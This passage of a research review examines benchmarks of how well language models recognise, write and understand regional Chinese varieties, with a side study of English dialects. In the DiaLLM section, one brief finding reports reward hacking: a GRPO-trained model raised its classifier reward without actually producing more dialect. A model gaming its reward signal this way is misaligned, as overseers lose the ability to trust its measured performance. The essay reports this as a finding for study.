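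By the same calculation, the human margin for Malaysia fits all 516 Malaysian questions, but the models' margins fit only about 415. The models may have answered fewer questions than the people, or their margins may come from an earlier version of the dataset.

It is also unclear whether the people tested had written any of the questions. They probably didn't answer only their own, because they would have known the answers and scored higher. But a writer who had helped choose the topics and followed the same guidelines for designing wrong answers would find even a colleague's questions easier. *GAIN* avoided this by recruiting people who had played no part in checking its questions.

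People may have had another advantage in knowing which region they were being tested on, since the basic prompt for the models did not name one. This matters for an expression like 踢球, which literally means "kick a ball" but can refer to the chocolate drink Milo in Malaysia and Singapore. When Zheng and colleagues named the region and asked five models to answer as experts on it, average accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.9 points, depending on the region. An advantage of that size could explain the gap of less than one point between people and the best model on Hong Kong questions, but not the gap of almost 22 points on Singaporean ones.

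### What should a human baseline report?

Published recommendations agree on most of the basic information that researchers should report about a human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, lists the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the test conditions and any differences from the models' test. Declerck and colleagues add the participants' languages, cultural background and pay, the guidelines they received, and the method for combining their answers. They also ask researchers to publish each person's answers so others can recalculate the baseline. Cowley and colleagues advise against testing members of the research team, who may have fixed ideas about how to do the task.

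The two Chinese benchmarks meet few of these recommendations:

| Recommendation | C4STYLI | RegioZH |
|---|---|---|
| State the number of people tested | Yes, two | No |
| Describe them and their recruitment | Partly; describes 12 annotators but not which people took this test | No; describes only the writers and reviewers |
| Exclude the research team and question writers | Not stated | Not stated |
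| Use the same questions for people and models | Apparently | Apparently, except perhaps for Malaysia |
| Give people and models the same instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Report variation between people | Only through alpha | No |
| Explain how answers were combined | No | No |

Both teams may have tested people carefully, but readers cannot check this without the missing detail, so small differences between people and models deserve little weight.

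### Can models replace human judges?

Zheng and colleagues also used models as judges in their error analysis. In one task, the judges decided whether a model had correctly explained the regional words in a question. In the other, they sorted wrong answers by cause: a misunderstood term, missing social or cultural knowledge, or something else. Each decision was the majority vote of three commercial models.

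To test this method, three people familiar with regional Chinese judged 100 cases from each task and could look things up. The models' majority vote agreed with them on 87% of the explanations and 84% of the causes. With only 100 cases per task, the margins of error are wide, about 79% to 92% for explanations and 76% to 90% for causes. The best single model, GPT-5.4, reached 85% and 83%, so the majority vote improved on it by only two cases and one case.

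The paper also gives kappas of 0.788 for explanations and 0.740 for causes. The first is too high, because an explanation is either correct or incorrect, and with two labels and 87% agreement, kappa cannot exceed about 0.74. Both reported values imply a chance agreement of about 39%, which is plausible for the three causes but not for a yes-or-no judgement. The agreement percentages are therefore safer to rely on than the kappas.

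Whether 87% is good depends on how often the three people agreed with one another, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. The models would be nearly as good as another person if people agreed on 88% of the cases, but clearly worse if they agreed on 98%. Part of the disagreement may also arise because the paper's description of the task treats an explanation as incorrect if it omits a regional term, while the judges' prompt allows minor omissions.

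Errors by the judges can distort comparisons between regions. If they are wrong 13% of the time in both directions, a real difference of 20 points would appear as about 15. The distortion would be more serious if the judges knew some regions' vocabulary less well than others', because they could then accept a wrong explanation of a Singaporean word but catch a similar mistake about a Taiwanese one. The agreement figures combine all the regions, so they cannot show whether this happened.

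## Do models grasp a regional style or only the words that mark it?

A model may assign a text to Hong Kong because it recognises how people there tend to phrase things, or only because the text contains a local word. To try to tell these apart, Wang and colleagues asked models to write titles and slogans in each region's style, and scrambled word order to see what a model's internal representation of the style depends on. They concluded that models have only a superficial grasp of Hong Kong style. The writing experiment gives this some support, but the scrambling result has another explanation.

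### What happened when models wrote the texts?

The 18 entries from the recognition test wrote a Chinese title for a film in the style of Hong Kong or the mainland, based on its English title and plot summary. For slogans, they received the brand, product and year. The prompts resembled those in the recognition test but contained no example texts, because some models had relied heavily on the examples.

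Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers to judge the results, one for titles and one for slogans. Each text first passes through Qwen3-8B, which is also one of the tested models. The classifier, a small neural network, takes the activations (the numbers that Qwen3-8B computes internally) from two of the last layers, averages them over the text and chooses a region. The title classifier was 82.13% accurate and the slogan classifier 89.73%. A model's score is the share of its texts that the classifier assigned to the requested region:

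| | Hong Kong titles | Mainland titles | Hong Kong slogans | Mainland slogans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.6% | 73.2% | 59.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 88.6% | 81.4% | 53.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.3% | 68.9% | 70.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82.8% | 21.5% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Average of all 18 | 81.2% | 64.7% | 53.1% | 62.5% |

A high score for one region means little without the score for the other. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Gemma 3 4B's Hong Kong titles to Hong Kong, but it also assigned 78.5% of the model's mainland titles there, so the instruction barely changed the titles. On average, asking for Hong Kong style instead of mainland style raised the share of texts classified as Hong Kong by 46 points for titles but only 16 for slogans.

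The models therefore wrote titles better than slogans, although they had recognised slogans better. Wang and colleagues again suggest length as the reason, since a short title gives a writer fewer chances to make mistakes.

They also conclude that a model that is good at recognition is not necessarily good at generation. Their scores support this more for slogans than for titles. Across the 18 entries, the correlation between recognition accuracy and average writing score is about 0.40 for slogans but 0.77 for titles, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The models that recognised titles best generally wrote them best too.

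People checked a sample of 240 titles and 240 slogans from each of GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. One annotator from Hong Kong and one from the mainland judged whether each text was closer to Hong Kong style, mainland style or not clearly either, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was higher than in the recognition test, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.776 compared with 0.613. The two tasks offered different options, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but the difference would be consistent with models expressing a regional style more obviously than professional writers do.

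### Did the models exaggerate the styles?

GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% on Hong Kong titles, which is higher than the accuracy of the classifier used for scoring. If that classifier were equally accurate for both regions, it would assign only about 82% of real Hong Kong titles to Hong Kong. Ten of the 18 entries scored above 82%.

The classifier may recognise real Hong Kong titles more reliably than real mainland ones, which would help to explain why 17 of the 18 entries scored higher on Hong Kong titles. Its 82% accuracy could, for example, come from recognising 94% of real Hong Kong titles and 70% of real mainland ones. Wang and colleagues do not report the classifier's recall by region, which would show whether its errors are uneven in this way.

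Another explanation is that the models' titles are more typical of each region than real titles are. Adding a model's two scores gives a rough test of this. Because the real titles come in pairs, the classifier's recalls for them must add up to twice its accuracy, or 164.3%, however its errors are split between the regions. The total is 170.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and 166.8% for GPT-4.1. An uneven split of errors can therefore explain much of GPT-4.1's 93.6%, but not why the classifier could separate the best models' titles at least as well as real ones. The excess over 164.3% is small enough to be chance, since the test set has only 520 films.

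Some models may have remembered the official titles. They may also have made the contrast between mainland and Hong Kong titles too regular. Wong and colleagues found that real titles are less consistent. For the film *Materialists*, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning wrote a literal translation for the mainland and "A New York Love Dilemma" for Hong Kong, which is the contrast the recognition prompts described. If the generation prompts described it too, a model could produce such a pair for any film by following instructions.

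The slogan scores, by contrast, may be too low. The slogans in C4STYLI average about 47 characters, and many come from the subtitles of video advertisements. Common words in the Hong Kong slogans include the Cantonese 俾 ("give"), 嘢 ("thing") and 真係 ("really"). If a model writes a one-sentence slogan in Written Chinese, it uses none of these words, so the classifier might mistake a plausible Hong Kong slogan for a mainland one.

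### Is writing "Hong Kong" a sign of shallow knowledge?

Wang and colleagues' main example of shallow writing is a pair of slogans that DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning wrote for the insurer China Life. The mainland slogan was a promise to safeguard the customer's peace for a lifetime, and the Hong Kong slogan was a promise to protect every family in Hong Kong. Wang and colleagues report that the model often inserted 香港 ("Hong Kong") in this way instead of adopting local humour or phrasing.

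The criticism is plausible, but it doesn't include a count of how often the models named the place, and advertisers name it too. In C4STYLI's own list of frequent words, 香港 ("Hong Kong") is near the top for Hong Kong slogans and 中国 ("China") is at the top for mainland ones. A fairer test would compare how often models and advertisers name the place. Researchers could also delete the name from the models' slogans and see how many the classifier still assigned to Hong Kong.

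### Do English dialects show the same gap?

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap in English. Their starting point is that models increasingly understand dialects but still reply in standard, American-leaning English. They wanted to know which kinds of training make a model better at handling dialect in its input and which make it better at writing dialect.

They trained three small open models on about 20 million tokens of text from 18 varieties of English. They then fine-tuned separate versions for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using answers that a rule-based program had converted into each dialect. In the last stage, they compared three methods of teaching the models to prefer dialect:

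- DPO learns from pairs of ready-made answers, with the dialect version marked as better than the standard one.
- GRPO and GSPO have the model write several answers and reinforce the ones that score highest. Dialect features found by a classifier made up 80% of the score, and preserving the meaning made up the rest. The two methods differ in how they assign credit within an answer.

The last stage hardly affected the benchmark scores. For example, the Australian version of Llama 3.1 8B classified the sentiment of texts with 87.2% to 87.4% accuracy, whichever method Painter and colleagues used for that stage and even if they skipped it. But the methods did change what the models wrote. Painter and colleagues call this contrast the robustness–generation gap.

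To measure the change, two annotators per variety compared answers from different versions of Llama to 25 casual questions, such as what makes a good breakfast. They chose the answer that sounded more dialectal, without knowing which version had written it. The percentages leave out ties:

| Share of choices for the first version | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect fine-tuning, against the standard model | 48% | 84% | 87% |
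| GRPO for one variety, against GRPO for all three together | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| Dialect fine-tuning plus GRPO, against dialect fine-tuning alone | 46% | 55% | 38% |

Fine-tuning on a dialect made the answers noticeably more dialectal for Indian and Northern British English, but not for Australian English. Rewarding dialect features with GRPO did not clearly improve the answers further. When annotators chose among all three methods, they picked DPO most often for Indian and Northern British English and GSPO for Australian English.

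GRPO produced the highest density of dialect features according to the classifier that supplied its reward. But in a separate rule-based count, it produced the fewest recognisable markers for Llama and Qwen. For Qwen, the count was 0.87 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 2.34 after fine-tuning alone. The model had learned to score well on the classifier without sounding more like a speaker of the dialect.

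The annotators also seem to have responded to more than the number of markers. When they compared answers from GRPO with answers from fine-tuning alone, the ones they chose contained more contractions, such as "it's", but not reliably more dialect markers. A natural, informal tone may therefore help make an answer sound like dialect.

These judgements are weak evidence about the finer distinctions. Chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators averaged 0.44 for Northern British English but only 0.02 for Australian English. In the comparison of GRPO with fine-tuning alone, 18 to 28 of the 50 judgements were ties. Painter and colleagues say they paid the annotators who were not authors, so some annotators may have belonged to the research team.

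*DiaLLM* also gives a reason to be careful with C4STYLI's automatic scores. Painter and colleagues trained a second classifier on existing English texts to identify which variety of English the models' answers were in. It labelled over 80% of the Northern British answers as Australian and was never more than 8% accurate on them, although people had found such answers clearly dialectal. They attribute the failure to a change of register, because the classifier was trained on texts collected for sentiment and sarcasm research, not on conversational replies. C4STYLI's slogan classifier may have been unreliable on the models' slogans for a similar reason.

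C4STYLI compares how well models name a text's region with how well they write in that region's style, while the benchmarks in *DiaLLM* mostly test whether a model can do ordinary tasks with dialect input. In both, however, reading scores were a poor substitute for testing writing directly.

### What did shuffling the words show?

Wang and colleagues next looked inside Qwen3-8B with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to find out what information they hold. The classifiers that judged the generated texts work in a similar way. The one that read Qwen3-8B's activations labelled about 82% of film titles correctly, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B itself when prompted. The classifier had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled titles, but the activations evidently contain more information about a title's region than the model's answers show.

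The shuffling experiment tests whether this information comes from individual words or from the way they fit together. It had four steps:

1. Wang and colleagues ran texts of known origin through Qwen3-8B, without changing the model, and recorded the activations.
2. They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a number *z*. If positive values stand for Hong Kong, the probability of Hong Kong is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and the probability of the mainland is the remainder.
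3. They ran other texts through the model and noted the probability that the probe gave to each text's true region.
4. They shuffled the tokens of each text, ran it through again and compared the two probabilities.

Shuffling keeps all the tokens but destroys grammar, parallel phrases and any wordplay that depends on order. A marker word stays intact if the model treats it as one token, but may break up if the model splits it into several.

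For Hong Kong texts, the probability of the true region stayed close to 1 or rose. For mainland texts it fell sharply, in many cases from about 1 to about 0. Wang and colleagues infer that the model recognises Hong Kong style from a few conspicuous words and mainland style from sentence structure. They conclude that the model does not genuinely understand Hong Kong culture.

### Could the probe be reacting to disorder?

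A probe that assigned any disordered text to Hong Kong would produce the same pattern, because it has only two regions to choose from and any shift towards Hong Kong is a shift away from the mainland. Suppose *z* is 4 for a typical Hong Kong text and −4 for a typical mainland one, so the probe gives the true region a probability of 0.98 in both cases. If shuffling adds 8 to *z* for every text, that probability rises above 0.99 for the Hong Kong text and falls to 0.02 for the mainland one.

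The mainland results make this explanation hard to dismiss. A probability near 0 for the mainland means that the probe classified the text as Hong Kong with high confidence. If shuffling had only removed the evidence for the mainland, one might expect a probability closer to 0.5. Mainland texts should also contain few Hong Kong marker words, yet the probe assigned many of these texts to Hong Kong after shuffling. Since it can classify a text as Hong Kong without such words, its high scores on shuffled Hong Kong texts do not show that it relied on them. The rise in some of those scores is also easier to explain as an effect of disorder, because shuffling adds no new words.

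A probe could plausibly link disorder with Hong Kong for two reasons. Hong Kong slogans often mix in English and Cantonese grammar, which may look irregular to a model trained mainly on Mandarin. Most slogans in C4STYLI also come from Hong Kong, so a probe trained on them may favour Hong Kong when other evidence is weak.

Research on grammar shows that models' activations do contain information about disorder. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind C4STYLI, damaged copies of 50,000 English sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a logistic regression on models' activations to tell the originals from the copies. The classifier also detected ordinary grammatical errors and worked to some extent in other languages. In pairs of Chinese sentences, it picked the grammatical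 one 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found similar information in all 25 models they examined. They used an even simpler probe, which compares the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models included four sizes of Qwen3, though not the 8B version. For the largest of the four, Qwen3-14B, the probe succeeded on 94% of 67 sets of English sentences. Such information was probably available to the C4STYLI probe, but neither study shows that the probe used it.

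Wang and colleagues' interpretation could still be right. Mainland slogans often use parallel structures and four-character phrases, which shuffling destroys, and the probe may have learned to treat their absence as a sign that a text is from Hong Kong. If so, the experiment would show that the probe needs structure to recognise mainland texts, but not how it recognises Hong Kong ones.

### Which controls would settle the question?

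The most direct control is to replace each marker word with an equivalent used elsewhere, such as 的士 ("taxi") with 出租車, while keeping the word order. Deleting the words would make the text disordered. If the probability of Hong Kong fell sharply after the replacement, the probe was relying on those words. If it stayed high, the probe must have been using something else, which could be regional style.

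Researchers who build classifiers for regional varieties already use controls of this kind. Sousa, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Portuguese Variety Identification with Cross-Domain Approaches*, cite earlier work in which a classifier labelled French texts as Cameroonian because they mentioned "Cameroun". To discourage such shortcuts in their own classifier for European and Brazilian Portuguese, they masked names and topic words in the training texts.

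Masking can also show that a suspected shortcut is unimportant. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas, 2026) describes a classifier trained to distinguish six varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland. Replacing names in the training texts with a placeholder changed its average F1 score by at most 0.7 points on any of four test sets, so it had not depended on names. But some of its most useful features were another shortcut, dotted letters that one dictionary uses to mark stress and that do not appear in ordinary Romansh writing. A control for marker words in C4STYLI would likewise rule out only the words on the researchers' list as shortcuts.

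A second control would add shuffled texts from both regions to the probe's training data, so that disorder would no longer be a clue to either region. The probe's accuracy on new shuffled texts would measure how much regional information the words carry by themselves, and the difference from its accuracy on intact texts would measure how much word order adds.

Shuffling texts that suit both regions equally well would also help. Wang and colleagues could use the film titles they excluded for being identical in Hong Kong and the mainland apart from the script. If shuffling also shifted judgements of those titles towards Hong Kong, disorder would be the likely cause.

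Even firm evidence that a model relies on marker words would not show that it knows what they mean. In RegioZH, Zheng and colleagues found that a model can attend to regional words without reliably linking them to their local meanings, although they left Hong Kong out of that analysis.

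## Do models understand what regional Chinese expressions mean?

The best models came within five points of people in four of the five regions in RegioZH, a multiple-choice test of regional expressions by Zheng and colleagues. In Singapore, even the best model was far behind people. Most other models did much worse. Models also sometimes chose the right answer even though they misunderstood the regional words in the question.

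### What does a question look like?

RegioZH has 2,607 questions, 515 to 536 each for mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Native speakers from each region wrote the questions from scratch. They had to check the meaning of every expression in a dictionary, encyclopedia, news article or similar source, and drop the expression if their sources conflicted.

A typical question quotes a remark and several possible replies. Depending on the question, the model has to select either every reply that shows a misunderstanding or every reply that makes sense. In one example, someone recalls going to the local coffee shop as a child and having "a cup of 踢球", which literally means "kick a ball" but here refers to the drink Milo. In one reply, the other person says they loved Milo too. In another, they misunderstand and scold the speaker for kicking a ball in a coffee shop.

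A model could answer this correctly without having seen the expression before, because "a cup of" suggests a drink and the first reply names one. The writers had instructions to avoid contexts that give the answer away, but a natural conversation is hard to write without any clues.

Many questions have more than one correct answer. A Malaysian example uses 保家信, which means registered mail, although its characters mean "protect", "home" and "letter". Two of the four replies are based on the literal meaning "protect home". One is that the postal workers will chase away thieves, and the other is that the letter protects the family's ownership of its house. A model must select both replies to get credit.

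Random guessing under this rule would score about 6.7%. Always giving the most common answer for each region would score 20.5%, which is a better minimum standard.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on vocabulary and surface features, such as the script. It identified the region of 94.3% of the questions, but it scored the same 20.5% on choosing the right answers. On these questions, recognising where a sentence comes from is much easier than working out what it means.

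### How close did the models come to people?

Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models, using a prompt that did not name the region. They also report human scores, though not who took the test:

| Region | Average of 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% (GPT-5.1) | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 78.1% |
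| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% (GPT-5.1) | 79.5% |

The human scores are similar in all five regions, while the model averages differ by up to 29 points. The averages for Hong Kong and Singapore are low for different reasons.

Scores on the Hong Kong questions varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly better there than on mainland questions (78.8%) and matched people within the margins of error. But three models scored close to random guessing: Gemma 7B (6.3%), SEA-LION (8.5%) and SeaLLMs 7B (10.2%). Without these three, the Hong Kong average would rise to 51%, while the Singapore average would hardly change.

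SEA-LION's Hong Kong result is strange because the model scored 74.2% on the Taiwanese questions, which are also in Traditional characters. It may have misread the instructions in the Hong Kong questions, which are mostly in written Cantonese and can be very short, such as 哪個誤解? ("Which one is a misunderstanding?"). A model that chose the sensible replies instead of the misunderstandings would be wrong nearly every time, even if it understood the expression. SEA-LION's individual answers would show whether this happened.

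All the models did poorly on expressions from Singapore. Only GPT-5.1 scored above 50%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came second with 42.7%. SEA-LION and SeaLLMs, both built for Southeast Asian languages, scored only 36.9% and 30.3%.

Ten of the 11 models did better on the Malaysian questions than on the Singaporean ones, usually by 20 points or more. This is surprising, because the two countries share expressions such as 踢球 and people scored about the same on both sets. Differences in subject may have contributed. Food and daily social life account for 34% of the Singaporean questions and 15% of the Malaysian ones, while government, law and culture account for 17% of the Singaporean questions and 29% of the Malaysian ones. Models tended to score higher on official subjects than on everyday ones, perhaps because there is more writing about official subjects in standard Chinese.

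The strongest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Does the number of correct answers explain the low scores?

The regions differ in how many of their questions have one, two or three correct answers, which affects the scores. Suppose a model gets 60% of one-answer questions right and 30% of two-answer questions. It will score lower in a region with many two-answer questions, even if it knows that region's expressions just as well.

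Zheng and colleagues corrected for this by calculating accuracy separately for each number of correct answers, then combining the results with the same weights for every region:

corrected score = 0.351 × accuracy on one-answer questions + 0.563 × accuracy on two-answer questions + 0.087 × accuracy on three-answer questions

Each type of question is weighted by its share of the whole dataset, leaving out the few questions with four correct answers. The correction raised Singapore's figure from 31.6% to 39.7% and lowered Hong Kong's from 45.3% to 35.2%. The figures for Taiwan (58.8%), the mainland (56.6%) and Malaysia (56.2%) changed much less.

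Hong Kong and Singapore therefore remain at least 16 points behind the other regions, but Hong Kong now scores lowest. Which of the two is harder for models depends on the scoring method.

The Hong Kong figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The uncorrected score is 45.3% in this analysis but 39.4% in the main results. Leaving out the questions with four correct answers cannot account for the difference. Even if the models got all of those questions wrong, there would have to be about 68 of them among the 520 Hong Kong questions to explain the gap. The whole dataset seems to have only about 45, judging by the reported score of 21.7% for guessing when the number of correct answers is known. The corrected score for Hong Kong is therefore less certain.

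### Do different prompts help?

If a model knows an expression but fails to use that knowledge, a better prompt might help. Zheng and colleagues tried two alternatives on five models. The persona prompt asked for an answer from an expert on the named region. The step-by-step prompt told the model to work out the region, explain the local terms and then answer. These are the average scores over the five regions:

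| Model | Basic prompt | Persona | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.6% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 69.9% | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 61.7% | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 48.8% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% | 34.0% | 29.5% |

The persona prompt raised the score in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, compared with 14 for the step-by-step prompt. Most of the persona prompt's gains were small, though, and Llama 3.1 8B accounted for almost half of the total gain. Changing the order of the answer options halved Llama's gain.

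GPT-5.1 gained most from working step by step, and it kept this improvement when Zheng and colleagues reworded the prompt. It lost its gain from the persona prompt with one rewording, scoring 69.0%, slightly below its result with the basic prompt.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have some regional knowledge that they do not reliably use. This is plausible for GPT-5.1, because the step-by-step prompt gave it no information about the expressions. The persona results are harder to interpret, because that prompt named the region, assigned the role of an expert and asked for an explanation, all together. A prompt that only named the region would show how much of the gain came from the role.

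Neither prompt came close to solving the problem in Singapore. The persona prompt raised the average score there by 3.8 points.

### What kinds of mistakes did the models make?

Some mistakes came from misinterpreting a word. In one Singaporean question, someone recommends "kopi po" to a person trying the local coffee for the first time. Qwen3 30B correctly interpreted "kopi" as coffee, but interpreted "kopi po" as strong black coffee, when "po" means that it is weak. It therefore chose a reply about iced coffee over the correct one, which said that a lighter coffee is best for a first try.

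In other cases, a model identified the regional meaning but did not apply it consistently. The word 做工 means "working" in Singapore and Malaysia, but usually "workmanship" on the mainland. GLM-4 32B correctly explained that the speaker was talking about earning money from work. It also recognised a reply praising a garment's workmanship as a misunderstanding, but it accepted a reply about the price of handicrafts that made the same mistake.

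A third kind of mistake involved social knowledge. In a question about Hong Kong's subsidised flats, Ministral 3 14B recognised that they are cheaper than private ones but rejected a reply about drawing lots to buy one, wrongly claiming that the government does not sell these flats by ballot.

Zheng and colleagues used other models to sort the wrong answers of three models by cause. They report each cause as a share of a model's mistakes. Multiplying by the error rate gives the share of all questions:

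| Model | Wrong answers | Misunderstood a term | Lacked social or cultural knowledge | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 7B | 58.5% | 39.5% | 10.4% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 40.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 38.6% | 22.8% | 11.8% | 4.0% |

The two stronger models misunderstood far fewer terms than SeaLLMs, but made about as many mistakes from missing social knowledge. Models with better vocabulary therefore don't seem to know more about local institutions and customs. The small differences in the table mean little, because the models used as judges did not always agree with people.

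### Are unusual sentences harder to understand?

Zheng and colleagues looked for other patterns that accompany mistakes, mostly in the same three models. They first examined the distances between internal representations, which were large for Hong Kong sentences in all three models, even when written in Simplified characters, but small for Singaporean sentences.

This distance is a poor guide to how well a model understands the writing. Qwen3 30B had a distance of 0.602 for Hong Kong and 0.085 for Singapore, yet it scored 66.2% on the Hong Kong questions and 36.5% on the Singaporean ones. SeaLLMs had similar distances, 0.693 and 0.099, but it scored 10.2% for Hong Kong and 30.3% for Singapore. The distance measures how different the writing is to the model, and a model can learn to understand very different writing or fail to understand writing that looks familiar.

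Converting the Hong Kong questions to Simplified characters also had little effect. Accuracy fell from 10.2% to 8.1%, or from 53 correct answers to 42. The starting score matches that of SeaLLMs and left little room to fall, so the result is weak evidence about how conversion affects models that understand the questions.

### Do models overlook the regional words?

A model might answer incorrectly because it gives too little attention to a regional word. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each token contributes when the model processes another one. Zheng and colleagues measured how much attention models gave to regional words. They left out Hong Kong because its questions are mostly in written Cantonese, where almost every word could count as regional.

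In all three models, Singaporean words received the most attention, but the models gave the correct answers to Singaporean questions the lowest probability. In Qwen3 30B, the regional words received 0.34% of the attention in Singaporean questions and 0.30% in Taiwanese ones, while the correct answers had average probabilities of 18% and 40%, respectively. The models evidently did not ignore the Singaporean words, but high attention does not show that they understood them. The differences in attention are also too small to explain the differences in scores.

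A more direct test was to ask the models to explain the regional words:

| Correct explanations | Singapore, right answers | Singapore, wrong answers | Taiwan, right answers | Taiwan, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 32B | 69.3% | 40.0% | 84.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.6% | 33.0% | 82.2% | 57.2% |
| SeaLLMs 7B | 10.3% | 8.1% | 46.2% | 20.6% |

When SeaLLMs answered a Singaporean question correctly, it explained the words correctly only about one time in ten. Even Qwen3 30B failed to explain them correctly for 40% of its correct answers. Some of these failures may be errors by the judges, but the pattern suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models understand the expressions, since a model can reach the right answer from context, by elimination or by luck.

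On mainland questions, about half of the wrong answers by GLM-4 and Qwen3 also came with correct explanations. These questions contain almost three regional words on average, compared with about 1.6 elsewhere, so the models may have trouble combining several meanings. Mistakes about social knowledge could produce the same result.

### Are the models too confident?

A model that has not learned an expression should be uncertain about the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had the three models assign a probability to every possible selection of options and took the most probable selection as the answer. They compared the models' confidence with their accuracy.

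The largest mismatch between confidence and accuracy was for Singapore, where Qwen3 30B gave its answers an average probability of 79% but only 6.4% were correct. Making all the probabilities less extreme reduced the mismatch without changing any answers, so it did not improve comprehension.

This is weak evidence of overconfidence in ordinary use. When Qwen3 30B wrote its answers normally, it got 36.5% of the same questions right. The scoring procedure therefore made the model perform much worse, and may partly explain its high confidence.

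The mismatch also was not consistently larger in regions where the models scored lower. It was smallest for Hong Kong in all three models, although SeaLLMs scored only 10.2% there in the main test. For Qwen3 30B, it was larger for Taiwan, the model's best region, than for the mainland.

### Which features make a question difficult?

Zheng and colleagues used logistic regression to test which features of a question were associated with correct answers. They pooled 6,261 answers from the three models to questions from every region except Hong Kong. The four features were text length, the number of regional words, the share of Latin letters and the number of switches between languages.

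Only text length had a reliable effect after a correction for testing several features, which raises the risk that one will appear to matter by chance. An increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.17, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. Longer texts may help because they give more context, such as "a cup of" in the Milo question.

Accuracy fell slightly as the number of regional words rose, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the number of regional words a consistent predictor of difficulty, which overstates the results.

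In a separate analysis by subject, questions about law, safety and security were reliably easier, and no other subject had a reliable effect. Questions about food, transport and other everyday subjects tended to be harder, but the evidence for each subject was too weak to rule out chance.

### What do Hong Kong residents know that models don't?

HKCanto-Eval, the Cantonese benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, also compares models with people. It includes 277 questions about Hong Kong culture and tests 23 models from 2023 and 2024.

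The researchers and volunteers wrote 244 of the questions in Cantonese, and 30 Hong Kong residents aged 20 to 50 answered them without a search engine. The other 33, about local geography, came from an online quiz with over 100,000 participants. The table compares people with the best model in each category, after the models had seen five examples:

| Category | Questions | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
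| Language and expressions | 49 | 85.8% | 79.6% (SenseChat) |
| Life in Hong Kong | 75 | 83.9% | 85.7% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Food culture | 59 | 81.7% | 87.0% (SenseChat) |
| History and landmarks | 61 | 73.4% | 87.5% (CLLM 34B) |
| Local area knowledge | 33 | 53.0% | 75.0% (Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B) |

People outscored every model in only one category, language and expressions, which covers vocabulary, slang and common sayings. Cheng and colleagues report higher scores for SenseChat and GPT-4o than for people on food culture, although they also write that no model beat people in that category.

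The lead on language is small, with SenseChat behind by about three questions. This assumes a total of 44 questions, which fits the models' scores, presumably because five served as examples. Without examples, SenseChat's score fell to 61.4%, and the best model was CLLM 34B, which had additional training on Hong Kong text and scored 77.3%.

Four models scored above the human average of 75.6% across all five categories, mainly because people did poorly on the geography quiz. Without the quiz, the human average rises to 81.2%, and no model with results in the other four categories exceeds 80%.

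The comparison is somewhat unfair to both models and humans. Cheng and colleagues removed questions that fewer than 40% of the volunteers answered correctly, which raised the human score, but picking the best of 23 models in each category favours the models. The people who wrote the questions were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the questions may reflect the interests of a fairly narrow group.

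One question asked about the origin of the Demae Itcho instant noodles sold in Hong Kong. 94% of people answered correctly, but only two of the 23 models did, Qwen2 72B and the much smaller Yi 1.5 6B. Guessing among the four options would have produced about six correct answers, so the models probably tended to pick the same wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues argue that models do well mainly on the parts of Hong Kong culture that Wikipedia covers, which would also explain their strong results on history.

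### Can models translate Cantonese if they miss its slang?

The models did much better when Cheng and colleagues asked them to translate 20 difficult sentences between Cantonese, Written Chinese and English. Given three examples, GPT-4o scored 98.3% and Qwen2 72B scored 96.6%, close to a professional translator's 99.1%. The same two models scored 68.2% and 72.7% on language and expressions.

The scoring explains part of this difference. Annotators highlighted the mistakes in each translation, and the score was roughly the share of the text without mistakes. The Cantonese sentences averaged 29 characters, so a translation that misunderstood a two-character word might lose only about 7% of the marks, while the same mistake could make a multiple-choice answer completely wrong. The translation scores therefore mainly show that the models could convey most of a Cantonese sentence.

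Cheng and colleagues also found that most models did poorly on Cantonese pronunciation. When asked to choose a character pronounced the same as another, GPT-4o was right 56% of the time and no other model exceeded 36%. Many instead chose characters that sound alike in Mandarin. This could also matter for regional style, since Hong Kong slogans often contain Cantonese puns, which are hard to understand without knowing which words sound alike.

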